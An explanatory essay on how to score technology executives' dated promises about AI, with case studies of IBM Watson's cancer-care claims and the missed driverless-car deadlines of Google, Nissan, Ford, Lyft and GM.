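# Technology executives' promises about AI and what became of them, from IBM Watson to robotaxis

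## How a promise about AI can be scored

Since 2011, technology executives have made many public promises about artificial intelligence, often with dates. IBM's executives promised that Watson, which had just beaten human champions on a television quiz show, would change cancer care. Google, carmakers and ride-hailing firms named years in which cars would drive themselves. More recently, the heads of AI laboratories have predicted when software will write nearly all code and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, will arrive. Many of the older dates have passed, and checking them is one of the few ways to judge how much to trust the current ones.

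This record gives priority to company leaders because they control the products they talk about and raise money on the strength of what they say. It also includes scientists and investors whose predictions companies and the press repeated. One example is the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Others repeated his remark in presentations for years.

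### Three kinds of claim

A promise about AI can include three kinds of claim, each with a stated deadline. A capability claim is that an AI system will be able to do a stated task. A deployment claim is that a system will be in real use at a stated scale. A replacement claim is that AI will take over a job, or a share of jobs. Speakers often make all three at once.

Tally is an invented product that prepares tax returns for small businesses. In January 2020 its maker's chief executive announces that within two years Tally will prepare a return as accurately as a qualified accountant, 100,000 businesses will file with it, and half the accountants who do this work will be gone. In January 2022 Tally matches a panel of accountants on a set of test returns, so the capability claim comes true on time. Adoption takes longer because customers keep their receipts on paper and in six kinds of software,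 somebody still has to sign each return and take responsibility for it, and insurers want to see results from two tax seasons first. The hundred-thousandth business signs up in January 2026, four years late. By then the number of accountants has risen slightly, because cheaper returns have brought in more clients, who also want advice.

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, blames many bad predictions on people who jump from one stage to another without noticing. Self-driving cars show how far apart the stages can be. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987. In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google. In 2026 he takes Waymo taxis around San Francisco, but the fleet is still tiny next to the number of cars in the city. Brooks thinks software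 usually needs 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50. These durations are harder to accept than the order of the stages, because they rest on examples he picked himself. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening them, he replied that everyone believes their own time is different.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also separates capability from deployment, and both from the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably accounts for some of the 69-year gap too,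 since they also report that framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Either way, a speaker who goes from saying AI "can do the work" to saying it "will do the work" may have moved the date by decades.

### Deadlines and lateness

The stated horizon is the time between the day someone makes a claim and the deadline the claim gives. If the speaker gives a range, the deadline is the last date in the range, and if the speaker says "next year", it is 31 December of that year. Strict scoring counts a claim as right only if it came true, as worded, by the deadline. A claim whose deadline has not passed is an open claim and gets no score, regardless of progress so far.

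Strict scoring counts a product that arrives a month late the same as one that never arrives, which is harsh. The slippage ratio distinguishes between them.

slippage ratio = time the promised thing actually took ÷ stated horizon

Tally's chief executive gave a two-year horizon. The capability took two years, so its ratio is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, meaning it arrived on time. Reaching 100,000 customers took six years, so that ratio is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The claim that accountants would be replaced had not come true by January 2026, so it has no final ratio yet. Its ratio is at least 3, and that minimum grows as long as the claim remains unfulfilled.

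The length of the delay matters as well as the ratio. A three-month promise that takes a year has a ratio of 4 but is nine months late, while a ten-year promise that takes fifteen years has a ratio of 1.5 but is five years late. An average over fulfilled promises alone will also make the record look better than it is, because the worst promises are never fulfilled and so are left out.

### What makes a claim hard to score

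In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for the coming year. A university team in Mexico broke them down into 141 separate claims and checked each one. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that many were so vague that they could hardly fail. The team now asks whether a prediction can be answered yes or no, names who will act, gives a date, can be checked against a public source, and has an outcome that an informed observer would think uncertain. "AI will transform the law" fails the first test, while a claim that at least five federal courts will use generative AI by December 2026 can be checked by counting the courts that do.

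Executives' promises run into trouble over hedges first of all. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner tell the story of an American intelligence estimate from 1951, which called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. There are now much better numbers on this. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz that asked people to turn such phrases into percentages. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked through the answers of 5,174 participants:

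| Phrase | Median reading | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Will happen | 100% | 91% to 100% |

The participants were mostly native English speakers, many of them highly educated, and they judged phrases out of context rather than executives' public statements. Still, if "could" means about 40%, most things that "could" happen by a given date should not happen by then, and a single failure is not evidence of bad judgement. Strict scoring therefore applies to "will" and to phrases such as "I'm confident that". A claim that says only "may" or "could" counts as neither a hit nor a miss, even if a headline dropped the hedge.

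Forecasting tournaments grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Executives rarely give a probability, so a true Brier score cannot be calculated for them. But if a flat "will" is read as 100%, every hit adds 0 and every miss adds 1, so the score is the share of misses. Counting hits and misses therefore loses very little information when the promises are flat.

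Promises with conditions are harder to score. Many promised dates are "subject to regulatory approval". A condition is part of the claim if the speaker stated it when making the promise, but it doesn't count if it first appears after the deadline. If a regulator rejects a finished product, a claim that was conditional on approval is neither right nor wrong. If the company never applied or had nothing ready to approve, the claim is still a miss.

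Some promises also use terms that only the speaker can define, such as Elon Musk's "feature-complete" self-driving at Tesla. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of past forecasts, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy quotes a similarly unclear prediction from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate they must be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear enough to score. Many promises that at first seem too vague to score can still be scored using a rule from Open Philanthropy, which is that a loose forecast can be judged if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer.

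People can reinterpret a claim after it is made. The Information reported that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. Charitable readers later took him to mean Anthropic's own code, but strict scoring uses the original wording.

Careful people also change their predictions after making them. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he meant taxis with no human help at all. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* relaxes this to include services in which remote staff can step in. The change makes his prediction easier to prove wrong, but it is still a different prediction from the one he wrote down. He also marked it correct in mid-2026, about 18 months before the deadline. He may well be right, but under strict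 scoring the claim stays open until 2028.

### The levels of driving automation

Driving automation has an agreed vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, defines six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever necessary. At level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 the system drives within set limits of place, speed or weather and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. At level 5 it can do this anywhere a typical driver could. The difference between level 2 and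 level 4 is who has to watch the road, so a level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a correction is still a level 2 car, and its driving is still supervised. A robotaxi, which carries passengers for hire with no human driver, needs unsupervised driving, where nobody is responsible for watching the road.

The levels are less useful for scoring promises than they appear. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the designers intend, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, and airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have qualified for decades. A company can therefore technically keep a promise of "level 4 by next year" without carrying any member of the public on an open road, so a scorer has to ask whether anyone must watch the road and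 where the car can go. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for everything from a car with no driver to one that performs any part of the driving. Even "a level 4 car" is imprecise, since the level belongs to whichever feature is switched on.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Even if each claim is scored fairly, the sample of claims can be biased. Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with supporters listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing failures. Lists of failed AI predictions are of the second kind. They collect famous misses and leave out routine successes, such as a chip company releasing a new chip in the autumn as promised. They also leave out technologies that arrived without any executive having predicted a date, although failing to foresee them is an error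 in the opposite direction. Including routine successes can distort a record too, because anyone can score well by predicting only what is nearly certain.

Repetition distorts the count further. Suppose an executive says "next year" every year for nine years, and the product arrives in the tenth. A list can record this as eight misses and one hit, or as a single promise with a slippage ratio of 9. The second description is better because the same mistaken belief produced all eight misses. The software engineer Dan Luu gives a real example. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 his date was 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

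Luu's work on Kurzweil also shows how much a score depends on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12, which were off by a year or two, as "essentially correct". Luu went through the list that Diamandis cited and arrived at 7%. The two men disagreed about what it means for a prediction to have come true, since the 12 "essentially correct" ones are far too few to explain the difference.

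A better sample comes from forecasters who write down their predictions in advance and later grade all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following one. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is 48% under strict scoring, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The gap can be much wider in a single year. The ten predictions from 2025 score 20% under strict scoring and 45% with half credit. The report grades its own predictions, which is a reason to prefer the stricter figure. It says its misses are more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which was a miss after a year but came true later.

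The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, which selects for boldness. Its issue of 15 August 2026 listed 12 forecasts, of which 5 were settled and 1 was a hit. Five cases are too few to show that only 20% of such forecasts come true. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. The one hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI rather than an executive, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the misses came from the company leaders Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Someone who was right half the time would still miss three out of three one time in eight.

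The fourth miss is Hinton's, and its grading mixes up the three kinds of claim. The Ledger logged his forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, which is a capability claim. It marked the forecast wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rise is good evidence against a replacement claim, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021.

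## IBM's claims for Watson in cancer care, 2011 to 2022

In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM spent much of the next decade trying to turn Watson into a medical product, and its executives talked about cancer more than any other disease. Several of their promises came with dates, all of which have passed.

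### How Watson answered a quiz question

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and the contestant has to name the person or thing it describes. Wrong answers cost money, so a good player also has to know when not to answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's researchers handled both problems.

Watson first identified the type of answer the clue required, such as a country or a chess move. It then searched offline through a stored collection of encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The researchers kept this list long because Watson couldn't choose a correct answer that wasn't on it. A quick filter cut the list to about 100. Watson searched again for passages that mentioned each remaining candidate alongside the words of the clue, and more than 50 small programs scored those passages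 as evidence. A statistical model then combined the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was right. If the estimate was too low, Watson didn't press the buzzer.

One clue read: "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson found a passage saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since both names appear in the passage. Another program compares the grammar of the clue with that of the passage and scores Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon.

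The model that combined these scores learned how much weight to give each one by running on old questions with known answers. By 2010 Watson was attempting about 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right. When the team tested the system on questions from a research competition, its accuracy was about 35%. It rose above 60% after they added components made for that competition and retrained the model on its questions. Ferrucci and colleagues took this as a sign that the design would transfer to new fields, and they had already begun adapting it to medicine. That was a fair reading, but the experiment also showed that each new field would require specialised components and a supply of questions with known answers.

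### Why choosing a cancer treatment is a different problem

Every quiz clue has one right answer, already written down, but a patient with cancer may have several defensible treatments. The best is the one under which that patient would live longest or suffer least, and nobody can observe this directly because the patient can't go back and try the others. Journals report how groups of other patients fared, and for many situations they report very little. A system therefore has no set of correct answers to train on unless somebody creates one.

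At a session in New York in 2017, reporters from the medical news site STAT watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson to advise on bladder cancer. Scientific American reprinted their investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The software would show its first choice in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. The group had to decide what to recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon pointed out that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist objected that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but the group still had to choose the colours.

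Watson's answers also went out of date. Mark Kris, the lead doctor on Watson's training, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Updating Watson took much longer because somebody had to add the new literature and cases.

### What IBM promised

Ginni Rometty, who became IBM's chief executive in 2012, made the best-known promises. In a December 2014 speech, she said Watson "can read medical records" and was "about to roll out for 1 million patients", and that the work was already under way in Asia (Economic Club of Washington, *Excerpts from the Signature Event featuring Ginni Rometty*, 2014).

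Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, made her boldest claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 18 January 2017. *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty* (Kuo, 2017) quotes her as saying that by the end of that year Watson "will have figured out what causes 80% of cancers in the world". *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (Zillman, 2017) reports that she also said Watson could sometimes spot cancer better than a panel of experts. She probably based this second claim on a study of about 1,000 cases at the University of North Carolina, which she described on the same stage. IBM later explained that a separate product, Watson for Genomics, had found extra mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of the university's patients. This result was useful, but it did not involve spotting cancer, because the patients had already been diagnosed.

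Rometty was more careful in a speech to a health technology conference the next month. Healthcare Innovation's *Cognitive Computing Has Put Us on the Verge of a “Golden Age”* (2017) reports her view that AI "could usher in a new golden age" in medicine if people shaped it wisely. In an interview from the same period, Healthcare IT News' *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty on inspiration, AI, Watson, advice to young women*, she said IBM's moonshot was "to have Watson help beat cancer".

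In June 2017, IBM made two more promises with deadlines, both for the end of that year. In a press release of 1 June, *ASCO 2017 : Des cliniciens présentent de nouvelles preuves* (2017), the company promised that its cancer software would cover 80% of cancer types. On 20 June, Rometty told CNBC that Watson technologies would reach 20,000 cancer patients, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*.

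She did not promise that Watson would replace doctors. In 2014 she said it was "not about replacement", and in 2017 she still said that IBM built technology to augment people's work. IBM's claims about cancer care therefore concerned Watson's capabilities and deployment.

### The project at MD Anderson

IBM worked on two systems to advise doctors on cancer care, each with a different hospital, and accounts of Watson's failure often treat them as one. One was the Oncology Expert Advisor, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM under a first contract signed in June 2012. Watson was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer, to advise doctors on care and help them match patients with clinical trials.

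MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project over about four years and shelved it in late 2016. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that the adviser never entered clinical use and that no other hospital piloted it. MD Anderson had also moved to a new patient records system without connecting the adviser to it, so the adviser had only outdated data.

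These facts come from an audit by the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson. The audit examined how the hospital had bought the work, and its title, given in full in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, begins "Special Review of Procurement Procedures". *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*, by Goldberg and Ong, reports that the auditors found MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules. The auditors expressly declined to give "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities" of the system. The audit is therefore good evidence that the project cost $62.1 million and treated no patients, but it doesn't show that Watson gave bad advice in Houston.

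IBM told Forbes that the project had been a success and "likely could have been deployed" if the hospital had chosen to go ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the out-of-date records, since a system that advises on current patients needs their current data. Lynda Chin, who led the project but left before it collapsed, told STAT that Watson was a powerful technology but that teaching it to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because doctors use abbreviations, make mistakes and write in different styles. There were also too few records, even if Watson could have read them all. A pool of ten thousand patients with lung cancer shrinks quickly when a doctor wants to know how people with one particular combination of features responded to one drug.

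In December 2014, when this project was two and a half years old, Rometty told her Washington audience that Watson could read medical records. She was describing what Watson could already do, so her claim has no deadline to check. Chin's account suggests that she was overstating Watson's ability.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it around the world. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. At one hospital in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson" and received the list of treatments in green, orange and red, with journal articles attached.

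About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson should recommend, and the software searched the literature separately for articles to support their choices. The doctors did not train it on how patients had fared. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this reliance on their judgement "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it on the grounds that his colleagues had seen thousands of patients. That is a reasonable case for sharing an excellent hospital's judgement, but doing so is much less ambitious than building software that discovers what works. Many buyers misunderstood where the recommendations came from. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group told STAT that Watson drew on how doctors treated colon cancer around the world and what had worked best.

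The method sometimes produced odd results. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally gave taxanes only when the cancer had reached them. The study Watson cited to support this was about patients whose cancer had spread, and the software could not explain the choice.

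In July 2018 STAT reported that IBM staff knew of worse problems. Internal documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Gizmodo Australia traced the documents to two presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, gave in June and July 2017. In an IBM press release dated 1 June 2017, Norden had said that studies showed Watson technologies "doing what we expect them to do". The two statements can be reconciled, since he may have been passing on complaints to get them fixed, but hospitals deciding whether to buy the product saw only the press release.

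The documents attributed the problem to Watson's training. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, engineers and doctors had used a small number of hypothetical patients and the preferences of a few specialists. Doctors who invent patients tend to include only the details that matter to the lesson, so software trained on those cases may make mistakes with real patients, who often have other illnesses, earlier treatments and gaps in their records.

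IBM, however, publicly described the recommendations as based on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). Both descriptions may be partly true. In the bladder cancer training that STAT watched, the doctors worked through invented scenarios first and planned to add real cases from their own hospital later. Even with real cases, the software would still have learned which treatment the doctors preferred rather than which one helped.

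Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, adds that the advice harmed no patients and that IBM called STAT's report neither accurate nor timely. IBM said that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and had received 11 software updates in the past year. It also said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The updates may well have fixed some of the errors, but the other figures measure how far the products had spread, not how often the advice was wrong. STAT's list of bad recommendations doesn't establish an error rate either.

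### How often Watson agreed with doctors

IBM's main evidence that Watson's advice was good came from concordance studies, in which hospitals entered their patients' details into Watson and counted how often its recommendations matched their own doctors'. Several hospitals compared Watson with a tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss each case together.

| Hospital | Cancer | Agreement |
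|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Lung | 96% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Rectal | 93% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Breast (2016 study) | 90% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Colon | 81% |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | Several types | 83% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon | High-risk colon | 73% |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | Not specified | About 33% |

The first six results come from IBM's press release, whose headline used the highest one. The Danish result comes from an unpublished study described in Scientific American. After the study, the hospital decided not to buy the product.

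The release gives the number of patients in a study of another Watson product, 2,620, but no sample sizes for the agreement rates. Without them, readers can't tell how precise the rates are. If 25 of 30 patients match, the rate is 83% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%. If 249 of 300 match, the rate is still 83%, but the interval narrows to between 78% and 87%. A rate also depends on whether a match with one of Watson's orange alternatives counts, or only a match with its green first choice. In 2017 STAT found that customers or IBM staff had taken part in every study of the product except one, and that all of them were conference abstracts rather than full papers.

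Even a large and careful concordance study could not show that Watson helped patients. Suppose a tumour board and Watson agree on 90 patients out of 100. Following Watson's advice for the other ten could help all of them or harm all of them, and the agreement rate would be 90% either way. A perfect score would be even less encouraging for a hospital with good specialists, because Watson would never change a treatment. The low Danish figure doesn't prove that the advice was bad either. Leif Jensen, a director at the Copenhagen hospital, complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies, so the figure may mostly reflect differences between Danish and American practice.

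IBM had some evidence that Watson changed doctors' decisions. Doctors at Manipal said that it altered their recommendations in 9% to 11% of cases. John Kelly, a senior IBM executive, cited this figure in his August 2018 defence of the products, which Medtec China summarised. But a changed treatment may be better or worse than the one it replaces. Finding out which would have required a trial that randomly assigned patients or hospitals to use Watson or not, then compared survival and side effects.

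Norden dismissed the idea of a randomised trial when he spoke to STAT, pointing out that nobody had run one for parachutes. The comparison doesn't work because a parachute makes an enormous and obvious difference, whereas a system that advises on cancer mostly chooses between treatments whose effects are close enough that experts disagree about them, which is the situation trials are designed for.

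The best case for Watson for Oncology came from a hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. It had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. If the alternative is a doctor with little training in cancer, software that imitates a leading New York hospital could do a lot of good even if it discovers nothing new. But the manager who told STAT about this worked for the hospital's majority owner and gave no figures on how the patients fared, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

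Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, another IBM product, had better results. It compared patients' records with the entry rules of clinical trials, and in a 16-week pilot it cut the time needed to screen patients from 110 minutes to 24. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reported that enrolment in its breast cancer trials rose from 3.5 to 6.3 patients a month after it adopted the software. Mayo compared the months before with the months after, so something else may have contributed to the rise. Trial matching was the medical task most like *Jeopardy!*, because the rules are written down, the evidence is in the text, and a person can check whether a match is correct.

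### The sale and the score

By August 2018 more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. In January 2022 IBM announced it was selling its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed it Merative. IBM had put about $4 billion into the division and received a reported $1 billion for it. The loss shows that the business failed, but not whether each promise came true.

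| Date | Promise | Kind | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | "About to roll out for 1 million patients" | Deployment | 84,000 patients by mid-2018 | Miss on the plain reading |
| January 2017 | Find the causes of 80% of cancers by the end of 2017 | Capability | Watson did not do this | Miss |
| June 2017 | Cover 80% of cancer types by the end of 2017 | Capability | 13 cancers by mid-2018 | On time or late, depending on an unconfirmed date |
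| June 2017 | Reach 20,000 cancer patients by the end of 2017 | Deployment | More than 40,000, by IBM's count | Hit |

Rometty's promise about a million patients had no deadline, but "about to" suggests a wait much shorter than three and a half years. After that long, IBM's own count was 8.4% of a million. She might have meant only that hospitals serving a million patients would have access to the software, but nobody published the figures needed to check this.

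Her claim about the causes of cancer is a clear miss. She gave it just under one year to come true, and when IBM sold the business five years after she made it, the slippage ratio had already passed 5. She may have misstated the company's more modest plan to cover the cancers that make up 80% of cases. But strict scoring is based on what she said, and her audience of political and business leaders could not have known if she meant something else.

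The plan itself is harder to score because IBM worded it in two ways. In the English text of the press release, IBM promised 80% of cancer "types", and 13 cancers fall far short of that. In the French text, it promised 80% of cases, and IBM's executives told STAT that they meant 12 cancers accounting for that share. On this more sensible reading, IBM had kept the promise by August 2018, when Kelly said that the 13 cancers represented up to 80% of cases worldwide. It may already have done so by the December deadline; if not, the slippage ratio was at most about 2.

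IBM comfortably met the last promise, by its own count. It said that its 84,000 patients in mid-2018 were almost double the number at the end of 2017, which puts the 2017 figure above 40,000, twice what Rometty had promised. "Supported care" could mean as little as a doctor looking at a list and ignoring it, but Rometty had promised only that Watson technologies would reach these patients.

IBM did best on the promises whose outcome it could largely control, such as expanding its list of cancers and signing up hospitals. The claim about causes depended on biology, which IBM could not control.

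### What a later system achieved

Software has since done very well on a related medical task. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described its study of a system called MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

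This is stronger evidence than a concordance study, because the test compared each answer with the correct diagnosis rather than with another doctor's opinion. But in practice a generalist would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, and success on simulated patients doesn't show that real ones would live longer. Diagnosis is also closer to a quiz than choosing a treatment is, because a case with a known diagnosis has a correct answer.

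Microsoft's MAI-DxO results don't change IBM's score, because the system has a different design and Microsoft published the results almost nine years after the deadlines Rometty set. But they are evidence against concluding from Watson's troubles that software would never be much good at difficult medical cases.

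## Driverless-car dates from Google, carmakers and ride-hailing firms, 2012 to 2026

While IBM was selling Watson to hospitals, Google, several carmakers and the ride-hailing firm Lyft were naming years in which cars would drive themselves. They missed their dates and some gave up, but Google continued. Its project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, opened a robotaxi service to the public in 2020, and was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026.

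### The promises

On 25 September 2012, California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person at the wheel. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said there that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until people would experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* paraphrases this as a much bolder claim, that the technology would be widely available by then. The score below is based on his quoted words.

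In an August press release, Nissan (2013) promised "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" by 2020. Its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, had some credibility on deadlines. He noted, Carsales reported, that he had promised a mass-market electric car by 2010 and that the Nissan Leaf was now the best-selling electric car in history.

More companies announced dates in 2016. In a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford said it intended to deliver a "high-volume, fully autonomous" level 4 vehicle for ride-sharing in 2021. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, went further and said the company would have it ready by then. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* noted that BMW and Volvo were also aiming for 2021, and that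 nearly three dozen companies were working on the technology.

A month after Ford's announcement, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer published an essay on the future of city transport. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, he wrote that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years, or by 2021. He also expected autonomous cars to provide all Lyft rides within ten years and private car ownership to end in large cities by 2025, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Four companies had now named 2021, but they were competing for the same engineers and investors and could read one another's announcements, so their dates were weaker evidence than four independent forecasts.

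General Motors (GM), which had bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo agreed to buy electric cars from Jaguar. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that the companies would build up to 20,000 in the first two years of production, enough for "a potential one million trips per day".

| Date | Who | Promise | Deadline | What happened | Score |
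|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin, Google | People can experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | Public driverless service from October 2020 | Miss |
| August 2013 | Nissan | "Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" | End of 2020 | Hands-free motorway driving on one model, with the driver watching the road | Miss |
| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride-sharing | End of 2021 | Rides in Miami with a safety driver at the wheel | Miss |
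| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | September 2021 | People drove nearly all of them | Miss |
| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership ends in large cities | End of 2025 | It did not | Miss |
| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | All Lyft rides in autonomous cars | September 2026 | People still drove most of them | Miss |
| November 2017 | GM | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Small paid service from 2022 to 2023 | Miss |
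| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 cars and a potential million trips a day | End of 2022 | At least 3,600 cars by September 2026 | No score: hedged |

Brin's promise is the hardest to score. In April 2017, within his five years, Waymo began giving rides to members of the public in Phoenix with a test driver at the wheel. If those rides count as experiencing a self-driving car, he was right. The table instead uses the date when Waymo removed the driver, because riding with one is much like taking a taxi. Nissan might deserve partial credit for its hands-free system of 2019, but it had promised several models and offered the system on only one.

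The table also contains only five separate errors, because Zimmer's three missed predictions came from one essay and one mistaken belief about how quickly the technology would spread.

### Why the dates slipped

A demonstration requires far less reliability than a service does. A car that needs a human to rescue it once every 1,000 miles on average would complete about 99% of ten-mile demonstrations without help. But 1,000 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would fail about 100 times a day with nobody at the wheel to take over. Google demonstrated its technology successfully in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel or pedals, but its public service began five years later.

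The failures that matter most for safety are rare, so finding them takes a long time, and proving that they are gone takes even longer. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. By August 2012, a month before Brin spoke, Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles. Human drivers would average 0.06 serious crashes over that distance, so a spotless record was almost no evidence that Google's cars were safer than people. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate (3 ÷ 0.21, a standard approximation when the count is zero). Deaths are even rarer, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that the equivalent distance for deaths was 275 million miles.

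Simulation and closed tracks help because engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, but only if they have thought of it or a car has already encountered it. Companies still have to discover the other situations on real roads. Each one may require new software, which the company must test to make sure the car can still do everything it could before.

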